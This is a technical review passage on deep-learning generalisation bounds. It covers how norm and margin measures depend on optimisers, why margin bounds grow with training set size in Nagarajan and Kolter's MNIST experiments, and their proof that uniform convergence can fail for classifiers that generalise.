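More recent work has concentrated on when each measure fails. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, find that many measures shift when they change one training setting that barely affects test error. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using two optimisers at the same learning rate of 0.01. With SGD and momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next), the path norm stayed near 500 and slowly declined after the network had fitted its training data. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 and kept rising after the fit was perfect. Test error was similar in both cases. Dividing the path norm by the margin produced the same pattern.

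The inverse margin by itself was steadier during training. It fell early under both optimisers and then levelled off. The weights' distance from their initial values, measured in spectral norm, drifted upwards under Adam and gently downwards under SGD with momentum. In these runs, the weight norms were therefore the less stable part of the normalised margin.

Zhang and Louis also repeated the label-corruption test, which had been the best evidence for normalised margins in 2017. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm followed one trend as the share of wrong labels increased, and at 0.001 the trend reversed. So a measure can separate real from random labels under some training settings and fail under others. Zhang and Louis did not run this test on the AlexNet set-up, so it is unknown whether the 2017 result is equally sensitive to training settings. The PAC-Bayes measures they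 tested were less sensitive to the optimiser, but typically did not respond to label corruption.

Zhang and Louis criticise measures that change by orders of magnitude with the optimiser while test error stays almost the same, and on that evidence the criticism is justified. They accept that a measure should depend on the optimiser where the learned function changes, since different optimisers find different solutions.

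Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended the 2019 design to altered test images. They trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean, corrupted and slightly perturbed versions of the test set. Norm and margin measures as a group gave mixed results, while sharpness measures were comparatively stable across clean and altered images. Many measures ranked networks badly when only the learning rate varied and much better when only the weight decay varied.

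Nakai and colleagues also tested how useful each measure is for choosing a network. In each of 26 sets of candidates, they picked the network that the measure ranked best and scored the choice from 0 (the smallest gap on altered images) to 1 (the largest). The average score was 0.132 for a sharpness measure, 0.135 for the size of the network's gradient with respect to its input, 0.178 for accuracy on held-out clean images, and 0.394 for choosing at random. The uncertainty ranges of the first three overlap, and Nakai and colleagues call the rankings exploratory because the results depend on a training-loss cut-off that the team had not fixed in advance. Still, input gradients are close to the Jacobians in Wei and Ma's bound, so the result gives some support for using stability measured on data rather than products of norms.

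All of these tests use image classifiers, and Nakai and colleagues say explicitly that their tests are not evidence about transformers. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) proves a bound for trained transformers. Each layer has three groups of weights, and each group has its own power p between 0 and 2, much as in the bound of Ledent and colleagues. The main term adds up contributions from the layers and is proportional to the steepness of the loss, so a ramp loss would bring in a factor of 1/γ. The proof does not show whether the bound would rank real transformers correctly. Testing that would take a study like the one from 2019, with many transformers and one training choice varied at a time.

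### Correlation and cause

Even a measure that ranked every network correctly might have no influence on generalisation. If a higher learning rate both increases the normalised margins and reduces the gap, the two will be correlated even if the margins have no effect on the gap. Jiang and colleagues try to account for this in the 2019 study by fixing up to two training choices at a time, measuring how much information about the gap remains in the measure, and taking the lowest value. The spectral bound scored 0.036 on this test, against 0.054 for the best sharpness measure. But the test ignores the direction of the relationship, so a measure that ranks networks backwards can still score well. Much of the information in the spectral bound also concerned depth.

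Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show why a norm can predict error without causing it. A bound based on the length of the machine's weight vector may match the measured error, but doubling the vector after training doubles the bound without changing any of the classifier's predictions. The length results from the data and the training rule, and it predicts error well only while both stay the same.

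Dividing by the margin removes this objection for linear classifiers, but not for networks with normalisation layers, whose outputs may stay the same when the weights grow. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay. The weights in the second run can be larger by any factor, so a margin divided by their raw norms would shrink with no change in test error. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by folding each batch-normalisation step into the weights of the layer before it, before computing the measures.

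A more direct test of cause is to add a measure to the training objective and see whether test error falls. Wei and Ma did this in their training experiments and improved accuracy. Jiang and colleagues point out that a failure would be hard to interpret, because the penalty might make training harder, or SGD might already be limiting the same quantity, making the penalty redundant. A success is ambiguous too, because penalising one property of a network, such as its Jacobians, can also change its weight norms and sharpness.

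## What happens to the bounds as the training set grows

The large 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues varied the network and its training but kept the training set the same. Nagarajan and Kolter instead trained one network on increasing numbers of examples, n. In their main experiment, the margin bounds rose with n, even though test error falls as n grows and the bounds have √n in the denominator.

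### One network, more and more examples

Nagarajan and Kolter trained a fully connected network of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST digits, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

This stopping rule makes runs with different n comparable. Cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights, so once a network fits its data, SGD can keep lowering the loss by making the weights and the margins larger. Two networks that stop at different points in this process can have very different norms and almost the same predictions. Stopping after a fixed number of passes over the data would not solve this problem, because a larger training set means more steps per pass. Under the margin rule, every network stops at the same raw margin, so one can set γ to 10 in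 every bound. The fraction of training examples below the margin then stays at about 0.01, and any other change in the bound comes from n and the norms.

Nagarajan and Kolter computed the 2017 bound and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, both of which multiply the layers' spectral norms by a correction factor and divide by γ√n. They used the random initial weights as reference matrices, so the correction factor depends on how far training moved each layer. The table gives the fitted rates and the change each implies when n grows tenfold.

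| Quantity | Fitted rate | With ten times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | Falls to 37% of its value |
| Distance from initialisation | At least n^0.4 | Grows at least 2.5-fold |
| Product of spectral norms | About n | Grows about 10-fold |
| Both bounds | n^0.68 | Grow 4.8-fold |

The growth rates of the bound's factors roughly account for its measured growth of n^0.68. The product of spectral norms grows in proportion to n, which leaves n^0.5 after division by √n. With five layers, a typical spectral norm then grows as n^0.2. The distance from initialisation grows as n^0.4, so the ratio of distance to spectral norm, which drives the correction factor, grows as about n^0.2. Multiplying n^0.5 by n^0.2 gives n^0.7. The distance alone would be much less of a problem, because dividing it by √n gives a quantity that falls, though only as n^(−0.1).

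The old VC bound does better on this test. With ten times as many examples, it falls to 32% of its original value, close to the 37% to which test error falls. The newer bounds replace the parameter count in the numerator with norms, which implicitly depend on n.

For a linear classifier that fits random labels, the margin bound stays level as the training set grows. A bound that stays level or rises therefore behaves no better than the bound for a classifier that memorises its labels. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, similarly argues in a blog post about these experiments that the bounds wrongly suggest the network just memorises each new example.

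Researchers had already seen norms grow with n in kernel methods, where label noise caused the growth. Nagarajan and Kolter found that norms also grew without added label noise.

### Distances between trained networks

In 2017, Nagarajan and Kolter argued for measuring distance from the initial weights rather than from zero, because the distance from zero grows with the square root of the width and the distance from initialisation does not. However, the distance from initialisation still grows with n, so another reference point might work better.

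They next considered the region that SGD can reach from one set of initial weights, over all possible training sets of size n. If that region stayed small as n grew, a bound could use the distance from its centre. To test this, they trained two networks from the same initial weights on two independent training sets. The distance between the trained networks, which cannot exceed the width of the region, grew with n much as the distance from initialisation did. It grew as fast even when both networks were trained on the same training set with the examples in a different order. The randomness of SGD is therefore enough to spread the solutions out, and no fixed reference point will be close to all of them.

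Every network on the straight line between the two solutions had the same test error as the two ends, so the region that grows with n seems to be full of equally good networks. Many researchers take a wide region of good solutions as a sign that a network will generalise, but a uniform convergence bound has to cover the whole region and gets larger as it widens. Small batches create a similar conflict, because the noise they add to training tends to reduce test error but also pushes the weights further from where they started.

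Bounds that use Frobenius norms measured from zero avoid the growth only while n is small enough that the random initial weights make up most of the norm. Above 8,192 examples, the distance from zero for a network of width 256 began to grow clearly, at a rate of n^0.42.

### Where the bounds behave better

The bound holds for every γ, so a larger γ might improve it. Nagarajan and Kolter tried the median training margin, a generous choice because half of the training examples then count as errors and the guarantee can never drop below 0.5. The median margin grew only as n^0.2, too slowly to offset the growth of the norms. They also varied width, batch size and depth.

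| Change to the main experiment | Bounds | Bounds, ten times the data | Test error | Test error, ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ set to the median margin | n^0.48 | × 3.0 | n^(−0.43) | × 0.37 |
| Width 128 | n^0.94 | × 8.7 | not given | not given |
| Width 2,000 | n^0.79 | × 6.2 | not given | not given |
| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) | × 0.59 | n^(−0.44) | × 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.066) | × 0.86 | n^(−0.35) | × 0.45 |

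The growth occurs at more than one width, but its exponent shows no steady trend, at 0.94 for 128 units, 0.68 for 1,024 and 0.79 for 2,000.

With 16,384 training examples, reducing the batch size raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while test error fell slightly. With a batch size of 32, which is closer to how people train networks in practice, the bounds fall as the training set grows, but too slowly to match the test error. The training set has to grow about fivefold to halve the test error and about twentyfold to halve the bounds.

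Shallower networks also do better, as expected with fewer spectral norms in the product. With one hidden layer the bounds fall, but so slowly that halving them would take about 36,000 times as much data at the fitted rate. For this network Nagarajan and Kolter added a third bound, designed for a single hidden layer. Part of it is √(h/n), which falls at a good rate but is still 0.91 with h = 50,000 hidden units and n = 60,000 training examples, so they plotted only the part that depends on norms.

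Cross-entropy is not the only cause of the growth. The squared error between the network's outputs and the correct labels has a minimum that training can reach with finite weights. When networks were trained with this loss until it averaged 0.05, the distance from initialisation still grew as n^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as n^0.315, while the squared error on test data fell as n^(−0.38). The paper does not give a bound for this case. Combining the exponents as before, with a fixed margin, suggests that the bound would be roughly level, growing as about n^0.1.

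### Other data and modern networks

In its blog post, Locus Lab repeated the experiment on an artificial task with two classes of points in 100 dimensions. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the batch size was 1, and the training set size n ran from 256 to 16,384. All three bounds rose while test error fell. When computed with the median margin, the bounds rose more slowly and roughly levelled off at the largest n. So a single hidden layer does not always keep the bounds flat.

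*De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) provides a partial replication with larger batches. On four-layer networks, the product of spectral norms grew with n at batch sizes of 16 and 128, and much faster than the Euclidean norm of the weights. On MNIST the product grew more slowly than n, but it is unclear whether the 2017 bound would fall, because that bound divides by √n. On CIFAR-10 the product grew faster than n, so the 2017 bound would rise faster than √n unless the margins grew too.

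The same paper proposes a bound that does fall with n. It adds the squared distance of the weights from a starting point to a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, then divides by n. After the division, both terms fell as n went from 100 to 10,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in networks of four and eight layers. This fits the MNIST exponents of Nagarajan and Kolter, because a distance that grows as n^0.4 has a square that grows as n^0.8, more slowly than n. But the theorem assumes fixed limits on the network's first and second derivatives, for all weights and all inputs. It also requires an extra margin that increases with the size of the weights, which the plotted formula leaves out. The experiments therefore support the choice of quantities more than they support the guarantee.

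Results for modern networks are less uniform. Zhang and Louis also trained their Fashion-MNIST ResNet on between 100 and 50,000 images and computed the path norm divided by √n. With SGD with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, this quantity fell steadily as the training set grew, and faster than the test error. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about a million times smaller at 100 images and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at 0.001, it fell by four orders of magnitude. Dividing by √n accounts for a factor of only 22 over this range, so the path norm itself must have shrunk by a factor of several hundred. Test error barely differed among the three set-ups.

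Their distances from initialisation, also divided by √n, depended on the optimiser too. In a 121-layer DenseNet, another image network, this ratio fell almost steadily with SGD. With Adam it fell and then rose, so the distance eventually grew faster than √n. A steady fall is compatible with the MNIST result, because a distance that grows as n^0.4 also falls when divided by √n.

The growth on MNIST is therefore not a general law about weight norms, but Zhang and Louis's experiments do not directly test the 2017 bound. Their spectral measurements are mainly distances from initialisation and ratios of norms, whereas the product of spectral norms drove the growth on MNIST. They also trained without a common stopping margin, and the weights of networks with normalisation layers can change scale without changing the function. Even the favourable curves do not meet Nagarajan and Kolter's requirement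 that a bound fall with n at the same rate as the generalisation error, because they fall too fast.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, analysed a simpler case in which the training rule determines whether a norm grows with the number of training examples, n. The ℓ_r norm of a weight vector is the r-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power r, so ℓ₂ is the ordinary length. Their model is linear with more weights than examples, and training picks the exact fit to the data with the smallest ℓ_p norm, for some p between 1 and 2. Once n is large enough for the true signal to dominate the noise, ℓ_r norms with r above 2(p − 1) level off, while those with r below it keep growing.

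For p = 1.75 the threshold is 1.5, so the ℓ₁.₆ norm levels off, but the ℓ₁ norm of the same solution grows as n^(1/3) if the number of weights grows in proportion to n. Changing p moves the threshold and can change whether a given norm grows or levels off. Zhang and Louis found the same pattern in diagonal linear networks, which are linear models whose weights are products of trainable numbers. In these networks, the size of the initial weights plays the role of p. They suggest by analogy, without proof, that optimisers do something similar in a ResNet, which would explain why one norm can rise under Adam and fall under SGD.

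The results on MNIST also conflict less than they may seem to with those of Dziugaite and colleagues, who found that most measures correctly predict the effect of more data. Their sign-error counts only the direction of change, so a bound that fell as n^(−0.066) would get a perfect score. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, cite both findings and conclude that better bounds based on some of these measures may be possible.

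Matching the rate at which test error falls is harder, partly because that rate varies. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that test error often falls as a power of the training set size n, with an exponent that depends mainly on the dataset, whereas a VC bound falls at the same rate for all datasets. They tested a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the probability that random weights fit the training set, rather than the trained weights. The bound followed the measured error curves well on five image datasets.

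Weight decay penalises large weights, which makes it an obvious way to restrain the norms, but it remains largely untested here. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes such a penalty. Zhang and Louis compare only optimisers and learning rates in their learning curves, so they do not test this.

### Bumps around the training points

Before attributing the bounds' growth on MNIST to uniform convergence, Nagarajan and Kolter tested another explanation, which they call pseudo-overfitting. Suppose a network learns a simple decision boundary that classifies every point with a margin of 1, then raises its output for the correct class by 9 in a tiny neighbourhood of each training point. No prediction changes, and new points almost never land in those neighbourhoods, so test error stays low. The training margins rise to 10, but the test margins stay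 at 1.

The usual proofs of margin bounds control the gap in the ramp loss through the gap in the raw margins, divided by γ. Here, with γ = 10, that quantity is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9 for every n. Any bound that relies on this step would therefore be nearly vacuous however large the training set, even though the classifier generalises. The problem would come from using real-valued outputs in place of predictions, and a proof that worked with the predictions directly might avoid it.

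In the MNIST experiment, the difference between the networks' average training and test margins, which measures pseudo-overfitting, fell as n^(−0.33) and was far below 10 for large n. Pseudo-overfitting therefore cannot force the bounds above 1 in this experiment. The minimum it does impose on them falls to 47% of its value when n grows tenfold, while the bounds themselves grow 4.8-fold, so the ratio of the bounds to that minimum grows about tenfold.

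The networks pseudo-overfit a little. The margin difference falls more slowly than the test error, which falls as n^(−0.43), so even a perfect bound on the margin difference would fall too slowly. But this discrepancy is small compared with a bound that rises while the test error falls. Having mostly ruled out pseudo-overfitting as the explanation, Nagarajan and Kolter turned to uniform convergence itself and looked for a learning problem in which they could prove that it fails.

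## The proof that uniform convergence can fail for a classifier that generalises

The bounds that grew on MNIST all describe the trained network by its weight norms. They may have grown only because norms describe too large a class, in which case a better description of the networks SGD returns would give a bound that falls. To settle this for at least some learning problems, Nagarajan and Kolter defined the smallest value that any uniform convergence bound could have for a given algorithm and data distribution, whether or not anyone could calculate it. They proved that this value is close to 1 for some algorithms whose test error is close to 0.

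### The smallest class that gives a guarantee

Consider an algorithm that turns a training set S of n examples into a classifier f_S. We fix any other randomness in advance, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples, so that f_S depends only on S. Definition 3.1 of the paper takes the algorithm's generalisation error, G, to be the smallest number such that the gap of f_S is at most G with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S.

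Definition 3.2 is the ordinary uniform convergence bound for a class H. It has an equivalent form that is easier to work with. Each set of datasets with total probability at least 1 − δ has a largest difference between a classifier's test error and its error on a dataset, taken over every classifier in H and every dataset in the set. The bound is the smallest value of this largest difference over all such sets.

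Definition 3.3 replaces H with only those classifiers that the algorithm returns on the kept datasets. The result is the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound, T. It is the smallest value, over all ways of setting aside datasets with total probability at most δ, of

the largest | test error of f_S − error of f_S on S₂ | over all kept datasets S and S₂.

The two datasets vary independently. If S₂ had to equal S, T would just be a two-sided version of G.

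Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller bound for a class with a single fixed classifier, but as Locus Lab points out, that bound doesn't apply to the other classifiers the algorithm might return. To cover the algorithm, the class must contain f_S for nearly every S. Suppose someone proves uniform convergence with value ε for such a class, by any method. The datasets on which the conclusion holds have total probability at least 1 − δ, so they are a valid choice of kept datasets, and T is at most ε. (If the class lacks the classifiers from a further small share of datasets, one adds that share to δ.) So if T is large, no uniform convergence bound for the algorithm can be small, whatever norm or description of the implicit bias it uses. T is even calculated with exact knowledge of the data distribution, which is never available for practical bounds.

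This result goes further than an older objection to uniform convergence. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training points, have infinite VC dimension, so theorists had turned to other tools to analyse them. That objection concerns the full class of such classifiers and leaves open whether uniform convergence would work over a smaller class.

### The idea with an artificial learner

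In his thesis, Nagarajan introduces the proof with a hypothetical learner. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with the same spread in every direction, and some rule f* gives the correct labels. The learner returns a classifier that matches f* except that, for each training input x, it gives the wrong label at the opposite point, −x.

A new input has zero probability of landing exactly on one of those n points, so the test error is zero. The training error is zero too, and so is G.

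Let S′ contain the point −x, with its correct label, for every x in S. The classifier f_S gets every example in S′ wrong, yet S′ has the same distribution as S because the Gaussian is symmetric. Nagarajan and Kolter call S′ a bad dataset. If S and S′ are both among the kept datasets, the test error of f_S and its error on S′ differ by 1, so T is 1.

Setting S′ aside works for one classifier, but the definition requires the same datasets to be set aside for all classifiers at once. Reflecting S′ gives back S, so the datasets come in pairs. Breaking every pair means setting aside at least one dataset from each, and so at least half of the total probability. If δ is below 1/2, some pairs remain and T is 1.

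After training on S′, the algorithm would return f_S′, which classifies S′ correctly; it would never return f_S. Uniform convergence still covers f_S on S′, because it covers every classifier in the class on every kept dataset.

The learner is artificial, since f* is built into it, and it needs a number of parameters proportional to n times the input dimension to store the reflected points. Nagarajan considers it essential that the region where the learner makes mistakes has very low probability and that the location of this region depends on the training set in a complicated way.

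### A linear classifier with millions of useless inputs

The main example has the same features but uses an ordinary algorithm, gradient descent on a linear classifier. Each input has K signal coordinates, where K is small, and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 32/D, independent of each other and of the label, so the squared length of the noise part is about 32 however large D is.

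The weights start at zero. For each training example, the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y times the output, which adds y times the input to the weights. After all n examples, the signal weights equal 2nu, which points in the direction that separates the classes. The noise weights are the sum of the n noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

This classifier's margin is its output times the correct label. The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to the margin, and the noise contributes the inner product of the point's noise with the noise weights. On a training point, the noise weights include that point's own noise vector, which adds its squared length, 32. The other noise vectors point in unrelated directions and together add a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation of about 32√(n/D).

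With n = 1,000 and D = 20 million, this standard deviation is 0.23. The third kind of point in the table is a training point with the sign of every noise coordinate reversed and its signal and label unchanged.

| Point | Signal | Its own noise | Other noise | Output × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 4 | +32 | ± 0.23 | about 36 |
| New point | 4 | none | ± 0.23 | 4 ± 0.23 |
| Training point with noise negated | 4 | −32 | ± 0.23 | about −28 |

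The classifier gets a new point wrong only if the noise falls more than 17 standard deviations below its mean, which has probability below 10⁻⁶⁹. It gets every negated training point wrong by a wide margin.

The algorithm can also memorise random labels. With such labels, the signal contributions would nearly cancel, but each training point would still get +32 from its own noise, so the classifier would fit every label with a margin of about 32.

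The linear margin bound, whose main term is of order AB/(γ√n), does badly here. The signal weights have length 2√n and the noise weights 5.66√n, so the weight length A is 6√n. The input length B is about 5.66, and the margin γ can be 36. Without constants, the bound is

(6√n × 5.66) / (36√n) ≈ 0.94.

The n cancels, so the bound has the same value for every training set size. With the factor of 2 from the full theorem, that value is 1.89, which is vacuous. The weights grow as √n because each new example adds something to them that helps only with that example. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect much the same cause in their MNIST experiment, where the distance from initialisation grew as n^0.4.

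A weight vector of length 6√n can typically reach a margin of at most about 34 on random labels. This classifier reaches 36 on the real labels, so its length and margin barely distinguish it from a classifier that has memorised random labels.

### The theorem and its proof

One might still hope for a better description of the class than the length of the weights. The signal weights are the same for every training set, and the noise weights are Gaussian with a known variance, which is a great deal of information. Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that none of it helps. For any ε > 0 and any δ below 1/4, if D is large enough, then

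G ≤ ε and T ≥ 1 − ε.

This holds for the plain error count and for the ramp loss with any γ up to 1. D is large enough when it is at least a constant times n ln(n/δ) and at least another constant times n ln(1/ε). With the constants in the paper's appendix, δ = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, these thresholds are about 11.9 million and 12.2 million, so D = 20 million satisfies both. The generalisation error is then at most 0.01, and no two-sided uniform convergence bound can be below 0.99.

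The proof has four steps, and the numbers above already contain most of them.

**The classifier labels almost all new points correctly.** The noise weights form a long vector in D dimensions, but it points in a random direction and is nearly perpendicular to the noise in a new point, so the signal determines the output. The paper's estimates are cruder than those in the table. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the output times the label is at least 2 on all but a fraction ε of new points and at least 10 on every training point.

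Let S′ be the training set S with all the noise reversed. The calculation is the same as for S, except that the 32 now has a minus sign. The paper's estimates show that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ/3, the output times the label is at most −2 for all n points at once, so the classifier is wrong on every point in S′.

S′, the training set with its Gaussian vectors negated, has the same distribution as a real one. Negating a Gaussian vector centred on zero does not change its distribution, and the signal and label are unchanged.

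**No choice of datasets to set aside removes every bad pair.** Choose any datasets to set aside, with total probability at most δ. Draw S at random, and list the ways in which it could fail to give a counterexample:

- S is one of the datasets set aside, with probability at most δ.
- S′ is one of them, also with probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The test error of f_S is above G, with probability at most δ.
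- f_S gets some point of S′ right, with probability at most 2δ/3.

These probabilities add up to less than 4δ, which is less than 1, so some S avoids all four failures. For this S, the classifier f_S belongs to the class, the negated version S′ is a kept dataset, and f_S has a test error of at most ε but an error of 1 on S′. So T is at least the difference between these errors, which is at least 1 − ε.

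With δ = 0.2, the four failure probabilities add up to at most 0.73, so at least 27% of training sets give a counterexample. In the worked example, the last two failures almost never happen, so the share is at least 60%.

The dimension of 20 million is partly due to loose estimates in the proof. The calculation in the table suggests that with 1,000 examples, about 350,000 noise coordinates would bring the test error down to 1%, and the classifier would still misclassify every negated point. Even so, that is far more inputs than examples.

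Another odd feature of the set-up is that the test error rises if D stays fixed while n grows, because the noise weights accumulate. With D = 20 million and 100,000 examples, the noise on new points would have a standard deviation of 2.3, and the classifier would get about 4% of them wrong. Real networks improve with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter regard the rising error as a side effect of a simplification, because the algorithm finds the signal direction exactly and more data cannot improve its estimate. If the signal varied around the class centres, the algorithm would have to estimate the boundary, which would add an error of order √(K/n). As long as D is much larger than n ln(n/K), this term dominates and the total error falls with n.

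The difference between 36 on training points and 4 on new ones is a strong case of pseudo-overfitting, much stronger than in the MNIST networks. The proof does not depend on this difference, because the result holds for the plain error count, which ignores the size of the outputs.

### Removing the noise weights

If we delete the noise weights after training, the remaining classifier has signal weights 2nu and is the same for every training set. Hoeffding's inequality alone then bounds its generalisation gap by about 0.03 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.2. This is a good guarantee for a classifier that agrees with f_S on nearly all new data.

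Nagarajan and Kolter accept this but do not think it explains why f_S itself generalises. Earlier work, including their own, had extended guarantees from modified networks to the original ones. In this example, the theorem rules out any such extension that would end in a two-sided uniform convergence bound for f_S. One could still argue separately that the noise weights hardly affect the output on new data, and combine this with the guarantee for the modified classifier. That would be a valid proof, though not one by uniform convergence over the original classifiers.

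### The direction of the failure

The classifier f_S does much worse on S′ than on new data, whereas a generalisation guarantee only has to rule out a classifier doing much better on the training sample than on new data. The theorem therefore depends on the two-sided definition of uniform convergence.

A one-sided uniform convergence bound would hold here. If we exclude the datasets on which the algorithm returns a classifier with test error above ε, every remaining classifier has test error at most ε, which cannot exceed its error on any dataset by more than ε. Locus Lab accepts that one-sided bounds work in these examples. But this bound is circular as an explanation, because it starts from the fact that the test error is small.

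Nagarajan and Kolter argue that existing methods cannot exploit the difference between one-sided and two-sided bounds. For example, the Rademacher complexity of a class is the same if every random sign is flipped, so the standard argument limits the gap equally in both directions. If a class contains f_S and the method has to allow for S′, the resulting bound is large, even if the final theorem limits only how far test error exceeds training error. The same applies to bounds from the VC dimension and from covers. The result therefore applies to the methods people use now, but not to a method that was one-sided from the start.

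### Larger margins

The theorem gives T ≥ 1 − ε for the ramp loss only when γ is at most 1. In practice people choose γ to make the bound as small as possible, but here a larger γ can make the generalisation error itself large. At γ = 32, the training points all have zero ramp loss, while the new points, with margins of about 4, have a ramp loss of about 1 − 4/32 = 0.875. A large bound on the generalisation error for this loss is therefore correct.

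The final guarantee on the test error is the training ramp loss plus the uniform convergence bound. It must be at least the ramp loss on new points, because it is a valid upper bound on that loss. It must also be at least the loss on the negated points, which is 1, minus the loss on new points. The table gives both lower bounds for the worked example.

| γ | Ramp loss on new points | Loss on negated points minus loss on new points | Guarantee on test error is at least |
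|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Even the best choice, γ = 8, gives a guarantee no better than the error of guessing between two classes. Nagarajan and Kolter prove more generally that whenever T is at least 1 − G for every γ, as it is in their examples, no γ can give a guarantee below 1/2 with probability 1 − δ.

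### Bounds that differ from one classifier to the next

T is a single number for the whole class, but most modern bounds give each classifier its own value. The bound in the 2017 theorem, for example, depends on the norms of the trained weights. If only a few classifiers had a large gap between training and test error, such a bound could be large for those and small for the rest.

In the worked example, a bound with its own value for each classifier is still nearly vacuous for most classifiers. The tightest such bound for f_S is the largest difference between the test error of f_S and its error on any kept dataset. This difference is at least 1 − G whenever S and S′ are both kept and f_S behaves as expected. These conditions hold for at least 60% of training sets when δ = 0.2, and at least 98% when δ = 0.01.

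Other bounds let the class depend on the training set. Wei and Ma's augmented losses, and Nagarajan and Kolter's earlier PAC-Bayes bound, in effect consider only networks with small signals and Jacobians on the training data. Locus Lab argues that this helps only if the restriction excludes the classifiers that do badly on that training set, and that limits on norms give no reason to expect it to exclude them.

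In the linear example, training on S′ instead of S leaves the signal weights unchanged and exactly reverses the noise weights. The two weight vectors therefore have the same norm, for any norm that ignores signs. The Jacobian of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so the Jacobian norms match too. Any limit on these norms that allows f_S therefore also allows f_S′, which misclassifies all of S.

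### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds look like an exception, since authors usually state them in one direction only. But the usual form comes from a stronger inequality. Let a be the average training error of a classifier with noisy weights, and b its average test error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ (KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where KL is the same divergence from the prior as before. The left side is small only if a and b are close, whichever of them is larger. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, it is ln 100, or about 4.6. The right side must then be at least 4.6, and the one-sided bound that follows from it is above 12.

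This is not quite conclusive, because a noisy version of f_S might do better on S′ than f_S does. The noise then weakens the guarantee when one converts the result back into a guarantee for f_S. Nagarajan and Kolter examine the two main ways of making this conversion.

The method Neyshabur and colleagues used for their spectrally normalised bound allows only noise too weak to use up the margin on any input. With δ below 1/12 and enough noise coordinates, this method gives a bound of at least 1 − 3.5ε, or 0.965 for ε = 0.01, so it fails as badly as the others.

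The other method adds terms for how much the noise changes the classifier's loss on new data and on the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter's own earlier bound for deep networks is of this type. For such bounds, the proof gives a weaker lower limit of about 0.22 − ε, which is 0.21 for ε = 0.01. A bound of 0.21 would be informative, so the proof shows only that these bounds cannot approach zero as n grows, although the true error does. This does not justify their description of such bounds as nearly vacuous. They leave open whether some other conversion could be purely one-sided, though they doubt it. None of this affects PAC-Bayes guarantees for the noisy classifier itself.

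### An infinitely wide network

The linear example needs far more noise coordinates than training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter's second proof shows that uniform convergence can fail without this condition. It uses a neural network with one infinitely wide hidden layer of exponential units. Training changes only the output weights, which start at zero, and leaves the hidden weights at their random initial values. The network is therefore a linear model on infinitely many random features.

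The inputs have D signal coordinates, equal to yu for a fixed vector u of length √D/2, and D noise coordinates with variance 1. A gradient step on a training example (x, y) has a simple effect on the network's output at any point z. It adds

y × exp( ‖(x + z)/2‖² ).

Each training example thus pushes the output towards its own label, and the push is much stronger at points that resemble it. Its exponent is about 1.25D at the training point itself, about 0.75D at a new point of the same class, and about 0.5D at a new point of a different class. Examples of the correct class therefore dominate at new points once D is large compared with ln n, and the network generalises.

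The bad dataset this time keeps the noise of each training example and reverses its signal and label. This gives a valid example of the other class, so the bad dataset again has the same distribution as a real one. But each new example has the same noise as a training example with the opposite label. That training example contributes with an exponent of about D, while training examples of the correct class contribute with exponents of about 0.75D. The classifier therefore mislabels every point in the bad dataset, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

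Because the differences are in the exponent, D needs to grow only logarithmically with n. With the constants in the proof and ε = 0.01, about 14,500 noise coordinates are enough for 1,000 examples and about 22,000 for a million. The failure can therefore occur with fewer input dimensions than examples, though it still requires a very rich model, here one with infinitely many hidden units.

### Learnable problems and learned ones

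These results seem to contradict an old theorem, which Nagarajan and Kolter discuss in an appendix. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) showed that a binary classification problem is learnable exactly when its hypothesis class has finite VC dimension, a condition equivalent to uniform convergence. The theorem therefore seems to rule out an algorithm that learns well where uniform convergence fails.

The explanation is in the definition of "learnable". A class H is learnable if a single learning rule comes close to the best classifier in H for every distribution, with an error that shrinks at a rate independent of the distribution. In the linear example, one algorithm does well on one distribution. This is a much weaker requirement, so the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis does not apply.

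Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2010) had already shown that a problem can be learnable without uniform convergence, but for more general problems than classification. As Locus Lab explains, they constructed a problem that some rule can learn for every distribution, even though uniform convergence fails when nothing is known about the distribution. Their result and Nagarajan and Kolter's neither imply nor contradict each other.

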